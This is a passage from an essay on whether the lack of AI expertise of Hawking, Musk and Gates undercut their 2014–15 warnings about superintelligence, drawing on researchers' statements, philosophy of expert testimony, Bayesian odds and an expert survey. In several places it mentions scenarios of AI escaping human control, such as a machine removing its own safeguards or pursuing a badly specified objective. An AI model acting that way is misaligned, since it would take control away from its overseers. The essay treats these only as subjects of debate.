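Sofge did make a good point about Musk's inside knowledge. Musk had written that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety. Sofge asked Vicarious, in which Musk had invested, what it was doing about superintelligence, and reported that it was doing nothing. George also wrote an article, *No, the robots are not about to rise up*. But Sofge quoted nobody from DeepMind, which Musk had also invested in and had named in his deleted comment. Scott Alexander pointed out in *AI Researchers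 On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that DeepMind's founders had agreed to join Google only if it set up an AI ethics board. So Musk was wrong about Vicarious but had some basis for what he said about DeepMind.

LeCun was less dismissive than the headline, which said that AI researchers "know better" than Gates. He told Popular Science that Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". Slate Star Codex quotes a longer answer, in which he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". His model was the bioethics panels that scientists set up before genetic engineering came into wide use. He also agreed with Bengio that there was "quite a bit of time". His recommendations were not far from what Hawking and his co-authors had asked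 for in May.

Bengio was more guarded still. Even Sofge wrote that Bengio had answered Musk's warning about nukes "without slamming the door on the future unknown". A year later, *MIT Technology Review* introduced its interview with Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), by saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines were "misunderstanding the state of computer science". But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things."

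He did reject runaway self-improvement as a description of the AI he knew. He told Knight that machine learning was painstaking, and that a program learned from millions of examples and improved slowly, "in very specialized ways". He thought the field was still missing something big, because people had to label the examples by hand, which is not how humans or animals learn. He also said that a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and give a reasonable answer to any question about it, which chatbots can now do. For the foreseeable future, he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over. By 2026 he too was warning that hyperintelligent machines could wipe out humanity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

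LessWrong readers discussing the interview in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks* (2016) saw that such people were hard to sort into camps. One pointed out that LeCun and Bengio thought advanced AI was far from imminent but approved of work on long-term safety, while Andrew Ng, another leading deep learning researcher, thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead. A doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory wrote that all three had changed their attitude since the *Popular Science* article. The student had talked to Bengio about it several times, so the comment is decent evidence about him but weaker about the others.

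Sofge had noticed a "common thread" in his interviews, which was that the researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. He took this to mean that they were not worried about it, now or in the future. He then asked why "random, unsupported comments", even from Gates, should change anyone's mind if the people who knew AI best thought superintelligence a low research priority. That is the testimony claim, and it is a fair response to the few lines that Gates wrote on Reddit. But a researcher may give a subject low priority because it has no funding or because nobody knows how to start on it, and neither reason would mean that the danger is small.

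### Ng, Naam, Hassabis and Calo

Ng had built AI systems at Google and by 2015 was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. The blogger korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, quotes him as calling fears of "evil killer robots" overblown and "an unnecessary distraction". Ng said that software was becoming more intelligent but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. He made both the error claim and the attention claim. In the best-known article about him, on the website Fusion, it was the reporter who wrote that people like Musk and Hawking were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Some people certainly had the fear Ng was answering, but it was not the fear in Hawking's article with Russell.

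Roger Schank, an AI researcher since the field's early decades, put the objection especially rudely. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a piece by him whose web address reads "Hawking is afraid of AI without having a clue what AI is". In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), Schank wrote that the failed promises of the 1980s had ended serious funding for AI that tries to build virtual humans, and that very few people still worked on it. As an insider, he was well placed to know this, and it was a good reason to doubt that such AI was imminent. But the few still working on it included DeepMind and Vicarious, which had plenty of money.

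In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a novelist who had once worked at Microsoft, made the plainest statement of the objection in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, published on Marginal Revolution. He began by saying that, as far as he knew, none of the three men was an AI researcher or had "worked substantially with AI". He then quoted Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng to show what "actual AI researchers" thought. He was combining the testimony claim with the majority claim and, like Sofge, had four names to support the second.

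The passage he chose from LeCun is about credentials. Some people had asked what would stop a superintelligent AI from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards, and LeCun remarked that most of them were not "A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". That may have been true, but it doesn't answer their question.

Naam's own argument was that companies have good reason not to build a self-driving car that has opinions, asks for a raise or refuses to enter certain neighbourhoods, because nobody wants one. This seems right, and it makes an accidental robot rebellion less likely, but it doesn't address a car that has no opinions and follows badly worded instructions exactly. Naam also mentioned that he was not an AI researcher but had managed AI researchers for many years. If that gave him some standing, it is hard to see why Gates, whom he had briefed on progress in search at Microsoft,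 should have had none.

In February 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told an interviewer about a four-hour meeting with Hawking, and gave the impression that it had reassured him. If Hawking had been afraid only because he lacked information that an insider could supply, that would be good evidence for the error claim. But in November 2017 Hawking said that AI could turn out to be the "worst event in the history of our civilization", so the reassurance was at most partial or temporary. Mind Matters (2018) quoted the phrase after his death, in a post complaining that he and Musk did not write as though they had "a grasp of the underlying situation". Hassabis was also an odd person to reassure Hawking, since by Isaacson's account he had put AI on Musk's list of dangers. He told Metz in 2018 that he found Musk's views extreme, but also that people should use the calm to prepare for "when things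 get serious in the decades to come".

In 2017 Ryan Calo, who teaches law at the University of Washington, extended the objection to Bostrom. In an essay on AI policy, quoted in the Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win*, he wrote that nothing in the current literature suggested that AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. He thought this explained why claims of a "pending AI apocalypse" came almost exclusively from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who "possess no formal training in the field".

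Calo argued from the state of AI that the three were wrong, and offered their lack of training as the explanation. Sofge had reasoned the other way, from their lack of training to the conclusion that they were wrong. Calo's explanation depends heavily on what "pending" means. If it means that disaster is near, his description fits Musk but hardly fits Bostrom, who expected human-level AI later than the average researcher in his own survey. If it covers any warning that AI might one day be catastrophic, the explanation fails, because several people with excellent training in the field had given such a warning.

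Bostrom is also a different kind of outsider from Gates, because he had written a book on the subject and readers could judge his arguments for themselves. Calo was himself a lawyer, and it was reasonable for him to draw conclusions from the technical literature he had read. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Calo, 2017), he also warned that a government with no experts of its own may have to rely on "the self-interested word of private firms". LeCun, Ng, Hassabis and the founders of Vicarious all worked for such firms. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask for their arguments and not rely on their reputations alone.

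Martin Ford used the objection the following year in the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), his book of interviews with AI researchers. He observed that none of the prominent people giving warnings was an AI expert.

### Scott Alexander's list

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, answered Naam, Sofge and the Fusion article in May 2015. He recalled that when he became interested in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people told him that real experts still did not believe in it. He complained that the articles kept quoting the same few sceptics and never mentioned that other researchers disagreed.

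He therefore made his own list, limited to full professors with highly cited papers in AI or machine learning and well-respected scientists in industry. Each also had to have spoken or written firmly, more than once, about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk" from superintelligence. (The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding.) The list had ten living researchers, and Alexander added Alan Turing and Irving Good. Russell came first. Another was Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton had said that future AIs "will not be under our control". David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, believed that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and called this an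 "incredibly dangerous scenario". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought its risks would start to matter in practice after that.

Because of the words "and/or", the list includes people who were not really giving a warning. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass us by 2050 and welcomed this because he saw them as our evolutionary heirs. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, thought that superhuman AI might come within twenty or thirty years and that everybody should be talking about it, but said he would not offer much opinion on whether it would be good or bad. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". The list is better evidence that eminent researchers took superintelligence seriously than that they all feared it.

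Alexander's list was still enough to refute Sofge's statement that genuine AI researchers are not worried. One prominent researcher who is worried disproves it, even though Alexander went looking for people who held that view. But the list could not show how common the view was. Ten worried researchers might be a tiny fringe or the most outspoken members of a large group, and because Alexander chose them for their opinions, we can't infer which from their number. Sofge could still have been right that they were an "extreme minority". The quotations from sceptics have the same limit. LeCun and Ng showed that one could understand deep learning as well as anybody and not be alarmed, but nobody was claiming that all well-informed people were afraid.

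A list like this weakens the testimony claim more. Russell and Legg have also said that superintelligence could be dangerous, so a listener who won't take Hawking's word for it can take theirs. Hawking's having studied black holes then has little bearing on whether to believe the warning.

One of Alexander's readers objected that the experts were self-selected. Many astrophysicists believe that there is or was life on Mars, he wrote, perhaps because people who hope to find it go into the field, and the same could be true of AI researchers who believe in superintelligence. Alexander replied that this was fine unless the same critics also dismissed outsiders as ignorant, because then they had "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader said that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but then the credentials objection is no longer a reason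 to side with the sceptical insiders, and we can only examine the arguments.

Alexander also thought that the two camps disagreed less than the press implied. The sceptics said repeatedly that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he and the leaders of the "AI risk movement" agreed with both points. In practice, he wrote, each side wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary problems and nobody to panic. He cited LeCun's answer and an interview in which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom reporters often contrasted with Gates, said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance of disaster was small. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) summarised Alexander's post for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter that Hawking and Musk had signed. She concluded that researchers agreed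 that hype was bad and research into the risks was good.

This is true of LeCun, Horvitz, Bengio and Selman, and it is the most useful observation in the post, but it makes the agreement sound wider than it was. Schank had called the idea that we need to worry about thinking machines "just plain silly", and if Etzioni's asteroid odds were right, there would have been little reason to pay even a couple of people. Musk, at the other extreme, had suggested regulation, which goes beyond preliminary research. Alexander also had help with the post from people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, both of which stood to gain if their concerns looked respectable.

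Alexander did think one serious disagreement remained. If AI passes slowly through the human level, people can deal with problems as they come up, but if it passes through very quickly, they need to have done the work in advance. He wrote that he saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the second possibility, "or really any of the technical work in this area". His complaint about insiders' competence was much like the one they had been making about Musk.

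### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk soon made the complaint himself. According to Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014 with LeCun, another Facebook AI researcher and two other executives. They tried and failed to persuade him that he was wrong about AI. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them. A few weeks later he called LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars, so he evidently respected LeCun's knowledge of the field even though he didn't accept his view of the danger.

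The quarrel became public in July 2017, when Zuckerberg said in a live video that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible". He thought panic could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and AI in health care. Musk answered on Twitter on 25 July, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

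Here Musk was using the credentials objection against an optimist, and it was just as weak. He did not name a mistake that Zuckerberg had made. Neither man was an AI researcher, and both had learned about the subject by employing, funding and talking to people who were, yet they had reached opposite opinions. Anyone who discounts Musk's fear because he did not work in AI has to discount Zuckerberg's confidence too. Zuckerberg could cite LeCun in his support and Musk could cite Russell, but they would again just be comparing lists of names.

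## When a speaker's lack of expertise is a reason to discount what they say

Few people who followed the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg could judge for themselves whether machines might outgrow human control, so they had to decide whom to believe. The testimony claim gives them a simple rule for ignoring anyone who does not work in AI. Philosophers have asked when rules like this are sound, often with doctors or expert witnesses in mind.

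### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between experts who disagree: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, what knowledgeable third parties think of their competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their record of being right.

Credentials are a kind of third-party opinion. According to Goldman, a degree or a professorship counts because people who already knew the field have judged that the holder has mastered its methods and basic facts. Nobody had made that judgment about Hawking, Musk or Gates in AI. Brooks and Etzioni had been judged competent in this way many times, but so had Russell, who signed Hawking's article. Credentials alone would therefore give a reader reason to prefer Brooks to Musk, but not to Russell.

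Arguments can help even a reader who can't follow all of them. Goldman suggests watching how each side responds to the other's points. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although a quick and polished reply may only show that someone debates well. Russell does well by this test because he addressed the sceptics' points about Moore's law and malice and explained why his own worry depended on neither. Musk does badly because he mostly offered comparisons with demons and nuclear weapons, and Gates gave his readers almost nothing to assess.

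Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. In that study, 38 per cent of the papers funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. He also warns that a whole discipline can share a bias, for instance if its members exaggerate their results to protect their funding, and that outsiders will struggle to detect it. AI researchers in 2014 had an obvious interest in the public not being afraid of AI. Musk had also invested in AI companies, but it is hard to see how frightening people would have raised the value of his investments.

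Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use such evidence well. They can notice that an expert has a financial interest, but it takes expertise to tell whether that interest biases him more than his rival's interests bias the rival. LeCun worked for Facebook and Bensinger for MIRI, for example, and a newspaper reader had no good way to tell which job was more likely to sway its holder. Readers have biases too. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* reports that people noticed good signs of expertise more often than pessimists had expected, but put too much trust in experts whose politics they liked, regardless of the experts' credentials. Someone who already fears AI, or already thinks the fear silly, could easily choose between Russell and LeCun in the same way.

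Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person in 2001 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something about the subject. Nobody in 2014 had a record of this kind on superintelligence, and a good record on nearer questions, if AI researchers had one, would be only indirect evidence.

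### Walton's question about the field

In *On a Razor's Edge*, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2014) described the appeal to an expert as an argument that a claim is plausibly true because an expert in its subject asserts it. Walton thought it reasonable to accept such an argument provisionally, as long as one is ready to ask six questions. Is the person a credible expert? Is the claim in the person's field? What exactly did the person say? Is the person honest, unbiased and careful? Do other experts agree? Is there evidence for the claim? If a listener asks one of these questions and gets no adequate answer, the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

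The credentials objection is most reasonable when it asks whether the speaker is an expert in the relevant field. Hawking was a great expert on black holes, not AI, so the argument "Hawking is a genius and fears AI, so AI is dangerous" fails this test. An earlier version of Walton's list also asked whether the source was really an expert or someone people cite for popularity or celebrity. That is a fair question about all three men, and it applies even more to the newspapers that put only Hawking's name in the headline of an article by four scientists.

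Walton also asks what exactly the person said, which restores words that reporters dropped, such as Musk's "probably" and Hawking's "could". Another of his questions is whether other experts agree. Eminent researchers disagreed, so an appeal to any one person, including Etzioni, is weaker. Walton adds that people very often cite experts without saying who they are, as *Popular Science* did when it wrote of "genuine" AI researchers in general after interviewing four.

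The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reason to doubt a claim. An undercutter takes away your reason for believing the claim, while a rebutter is a reason to think it false. If something looks red to you and you then learn that a red light is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it red, but you haven't learned that it is some other colour. The objection that Hawking was not an AI researcher is an undercutter. It takes away the support that his reputation seemed to give the warning, but it gives no reason to think the warning is false.

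### The value of a warning in odds

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a warning, this ratio is the chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the chance that he would give it if there were no danger.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will seriously endanger humanity, or odds of 1 to 9. An outsider then gives a warning. The reader thinks the outsider had a 30 per cent chance of speaking up if the danger were real and a 20 per cent chance if it were not, which makes the warning 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. The odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent. An insider is better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones, so an insider's warning might be 4 times as likely if the danger is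 real, which would raise the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the ratios.

| What the reader hears | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One outsider's warning | 1.5 | about 14% |
| One insider's warning | 4 | about 31% |
| Three outsiders who reached their views independently | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 | about 27% |
| Three outsiders who all repeat one book | 1.5 | about 14% |

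Three independent outsiders together provide almost as much evidence as one insider, but three who repeat the same book provide no more than one of them would alone. Goldman shows this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is certain whether the opinion is true or false, so it doesn't change the odds that the opinion is true. The same holds if a follower agrees 80 per cent of the time when the guru is right and 80 per cent of the time when he is wrong. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong.

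The three men were somewhere between these extremes. Bostrom's book cannot have been the source of all three warnings, but Gates said he agreed with Musk, and Hawking and Musk moved in overlapping circles. If the first warning has a ratio of 1.5 and the other two have ratios of only 1.2 each, the reader ends up at about 19 per cent. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. How someone came to agree matters. A person who reads ten alarming books and endorses the one with the best argument gives us some evidence about that book, even if he learned everything he knows about the subject from it. Gates's recommendation of *Superintelligence* was therefore slightly stronger evidence than a repetition of its argument, if he was a good judge of such books.

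Poor credentials move the ratio towards 1. If a speaker would have given the same warning whether or not there was any danger, the ratio is exactly 1, and a reader who hears him should stay at 10 per cent. A warning is evidence of safety only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger. None of the critics argued that this was true of Hawking. A critic can reasonably say that an outsider's warning is very weak evidence, but Sofge's conclusion that the men were wrong does not follow from their lack of training.

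An insider's reassurance is separate evidence that can lower the probability. A reader who gives Russell's warning a ratio of 4 and Brooks's reassurance a ratio of 1/4 is back at 10 per cent after hearing both. The majority claim applies the same reasoning to more insiders, so it depends on what insiders believe, and the outsiders' ignorance adds nothing to it.

### Trespassing and permission to trespass

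Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, explains more fully what goes wrong when experts leave their field. His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and colds. When medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. For Ballantyne, an expert in a field needs enough of its evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. People who know they lack either have a reason to be less confident, unless they can defend their confidence.

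Ballantyne considers three defences for trespassers, people who judge questions outside their own field, and thinks they can rarely use any of them. A trespasser may argue that the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, that evidence from his own field settles the question, or that his own skills carry over. Hawking, Musk and Gates could not have used the second defence, because nobody had conclusive evidence about superintelligence.

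Skills are harder to transfer between fields than successful people tend to suppose. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adapted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was very similar to the old one. In another study, experimenters asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters of them answered with a number, applying a familiar method where it made no sense. So Musk's success with rockets and cars is poor evidence that he could judge machine learning. Gates's experience was more relevant because he had spent his life in software, but writing and selling programs is still a different skill from predicting what a program will be able to learn.

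Some of the critics themselves came close to making the defence that AI research had no relevant evidence. Brooks said that everybody was just guessing when human-level AI would arrive. If so, an outsider who guessed the date was not ignoring anything that insiders knew about it. But while this defence makes an outsider's guess no worse than an insider's, it gives nobody a reason to be confident, and Musk had named a period of five to ten years.

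Ballantyne objects to trespassers giving confident answers to questions outside their competence, but not to their investigating those questions. Experts may also make conditional claims about what would follow if another field established something. Much of the *Independent* article is like this. It considers what could happen if machines became able to redesign themselves, and it calls for more research. Gates said only that he was in the camp that was concerned. Musk's remark about the demon was much closer to the kind of confidence Ballantyne objects to.

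Ballantyne also describes a way for a trespasser to get permission, which he calls an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. If a colleague from the other field tests your answer and finds it sound, you have a better reason to believe it. Hawking had an unusually good easement in Russell, who signed the same article. Musk had Hassabis, by Isaacson's account, but LeCun had spent an evening trying to talk Musk out of his view. Gates could have consulted Horvitz at Microsoft, who disagreed with him. Ballantyne acknowledges that a trespasser may not be able to tell whether his colleague is representative of the field. Hawking was in a better position than someone with no insider on his side, but readers would have learned more if the article had included the fact that many of Russell's colleagues were not worried.

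Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking very seriously the opinions of people in the field and the shape of their debates. Musk did hear LeCun out, but in public he seldom indicated why well-informed people disagreed with him.

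DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, objects to focusing on the trespasser's own reasoning. He thinks trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects the vulnerability of listeners, who may be unable to tell that the expert has left his field. This fits the discomfort that many researchers felt about Hawking. He never claimed to be an AI researcher, but people who heard that one of the world's most famous scientists feared the end of the human race could hardly be expected to discount the authority he had earned in physics. A disclaimer might not have been enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness in court cannot avoid trespassing merely by adding that he is not speaking as an expert. But that argument concerns courts, and in public debate, people who warned of a danger only when they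 had formal standing would often keep quiet about things that others ought to hear. DiPaolo's account also applies to confident reassurance, such as that of Brady, the Amazon roboticist, who was relying on his position just as much when he said that people would always be in charge of their technology.

The economist Noah Smith reversed the metaphor and wrote of "epistemic squatting", in which members of a discipline claim a question as their own and warn others off it even though they have no better answer than anybody else. This is a good objection to assuming that a discipline's members know more than outsiders about every question it claims. It applies to AI researchers only on questions where they had no better answer. They plainly knew more than Musk about what the systems of 2014 could do, but it is much less clear that they knew more about whether people could control a machine that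 nobody had yet designed.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with its practitioners. Collins spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves and learned to discuss their research well without being able to do it. Hawking, Musk and Gates all lacked contributory expertise in AI. Musk and Gates had better opportunities than Hawking to acquire interactional expertise, since they could talk to leading researchers whenever they liked. But such access doesn't guarantee expertise, and Brockman's testimony about Musk's reaction to a forerunner of ChatGPT suggests that Musk had learned less from it than he thought.

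If contributory expertise were necessary, the testimony claim would disqualify many people besides Hawking. Goldman allows for experts in a weak sense, who know the evidence and opinions in a field thoroughly but may be wrong about its main questions. Bostrom could reasonably claim to be this kind of expert on the prospects for superintelligence. Brooks had contributory expertise in robotics, but nobody had ever built a superintelligent machine, so on the control of one he could have had at most the same weak expertise as Bostrom.

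### When the argument is there to read

A speaker's lack of expertise matters less if he gives his reasons and the listener can judge them. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener should believe the geologist. But suppose both then give complete technical cases, equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow them, the geologist's reputation hardly matters any more.

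Yudkowsky used a wet pavement to explain the probability theory behind this. A sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it is running there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 per cent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. The night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" knowledge of the night. In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and those arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is a sign that good arguments exist. Once you have the arguments themselves, the sign tells you nothing new:

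P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky said that, in practice, hearing a speaker's argument never makes their expertise completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, which a listener cannot learn from the evidence in favour alone. Some steps in an argument also rely on judgment that takes decades to acquire. Yudkowsky said that people should trust E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on Bayesian probability, slightly more than Yudkowsky himself, even if both made exactly the same statement about it.

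An early commenter pointed out that people rarely publish their full technical case for an audience that can follow it, and that the arguments they do publish are often a small part of what convinced them. A much later commenter thought that laypeople now trust their own judgment too much. A single hidden flaw can ruin an argument, and popular cranks are good at making their audiences feel competent to judge. These points seriously limit the screening argument, which is nearly useless to readers who can't tell a good case from a fluent one and often don't realize it.

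The *Independent* article was only a few paragraphs long and far from a complete case. A careful reader could see how its steps fitted together and that none of them required a machine to be evil, but would have been unlikely to think of Littman's objection from the theory of computation. Russell's signature helped here, because he could be expected to know that theory and had signed anyway. Musk's tweets and Gates's Reddit answer contained almost no argument, so readers had little to judge besides the speakers' authority, and the testimony claim applies nearly in full.

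The screening argument also limits how much critics' own credentials can support their claims. Anybody can judge Etzioni's comparison of AI to a calculator, and his years in the field don't affect how good it is. His experience counts for more when he reports how limited current systems are, because most readers could not check that.

### Which field the warnings belong to

Hawking's warning to the BBC contained several claims from different fields, whereas Walton's question about the field assumes that a claim belongs to just one. The warning raises what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that needs evidence or skills from more than one discipline to answer responsibly. His example is the question of what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to answer.

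The *Independent* article claimed that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain. This is a question for physicists, and three of the article's four authors were physicists. On this point, Hawking was speaking within his field, and Brooks, who wondered whether brains compute at all, was further from his own.

LeCun, Bengio and Ng knew far more about machine learning than Hawking, Musk or Gates, so they were better placed to judge whether the methods of 2014 were leading towards such a machine. The credentials objection is strongest against Musk's timeframe of five to ten years, because he was predicting the near future of a technology he did not work on.

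Predicting dates further off requires forecasting, a separate skill that an expert may or may not have. Knowing how a system works may help someone predict its future, but a career spent building robots or search programs doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Brooks was forecasting when he wrote "centuries", and so was Etzioni when he judged an asteroid strike more likely.

Russell's main argument is about what a very capable machine would do if its objective left out something people care about. This is mostly a question of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose in order to get what it prefers, so a philosopher or an economist can check the reasoning as well as a roboticist can. But we can't learn from decision theory alone whether real machines will have fixed objectives of this kind, and someone who has never watched a learning system at work may take the mathematical model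 too literally. That is the best reason to include machine-learning researchers in the discussion, even when the question isn't strictly in their field.

Finally, deciding how likely a disaster must be before it deserves money and attention takes risk analysis and some ethics, and AI researchers have no special training in either. A researcher who tells the public that the chance of catastrophe is small may be speaking as an expert, but he is outside his field if he adds that the chance is therefore not worth thinking about.

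No one in the 2014 debate was an expert in all of these fields. Experts usually handle other questions that span several fields by working together, and an article by a computer scientist and three physicists was at least a start. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* suggests that an emergency may change the duties of outsiders. It argues that experts in other fields should normally defer to epidemiologists, but that conduct which would be irresponsible over vaccines could be obligatory over the coronavirus. The parallel with AI in 2014 is loose because AI was not an emergency, but both were new problems on which the obvious experts had little settled knowledge.

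### Grave risks and low bars

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He was also connected to the earlier warnings, as a former academic director of the Cambridge centre whose advisory board had included Hawking, Musk and Russell.

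Price points out that we already set different standards of proof according to what a mistake would do. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. He suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could destroy the species. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, that risk is around one in ten million. Even at those odds, a disaster that killed all eight billion people would amount to 800 expected deaths.

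If Price is right, the two sides have different burdens of proof. Russell needs to show only that there is a small but real chance of catastrophe. Somebody who wants to set the subject aside has to be extremely confident that there isn't, and Price thinks that even an expert should ask how likely he is to be wrong. This makes Hawking's credentials much less important to the debate in 2014. A reader who already put the danger at 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, had ample reason to support some research before Hawking spoke, and moving from 10 to 14 per cent would not have changed that decision. The famous warnings mattered mainly to people who had never considered the question.

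The obvious objection to heeding a warning just because the stakes are high is that this would justify any alarm. Anyone can say that a particle accelerator or a radio message to the stars might end the world, and nobody can prove that the probability is below one in ten million. Philosophers call an extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to make the bargain worth taking. If high stakes were enough, people would always have to heed whoever made the most extravagant claim. Alarms also compete for money and attention, and acting on a false one can do harm, as Zuckerberg had warned.

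Price partly answers this, since his first rule for new risks is to listen to the experts, as far as one can tell who they are. He cites Russell and other leading scientists, and does not ask anyone to act on a bare assertion. He also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that the cold could make its seals fail. Those engineers had designed the system and could point to data. An alarm is worth considering if there is a plausible account of how the disaster would happen and competent people who examine that account cannot quickly find a flaw. The cereal fails this test at once, but runaway AI did not, because Russell, Brooks, Bensinger and Littman were still arguing about it after examining it.

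A few researchers cost very little, so even a small probability that a warning is right can justify paying them, but a ban or heavy regulation needs much better evidence. The credentials objection is most sensible as a way to decide which warnings to read. Editors and officials don't have time to study every prediction of doom, and it is reasonable for them to prefer those written or signed by at least one person in the field. By that rule, an editor could have ignored Musk's tweets but should have read the article in the *Independent*, which an AI researcher had signed.

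## Surveys of what AI researchers themselves believed

One researcher's signature can make a warning worth reading, but it can't show what the rest of the field thinks. In 2015 *Popular Science* put the worried researchers in "the extreme minority" and Naam quoted four unworried ones. Neither cited a survey, although the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 and had already published a short version of the results in 2014.

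### The poll behind "1 in 5 experts"

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

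| Group | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |
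| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 18% |

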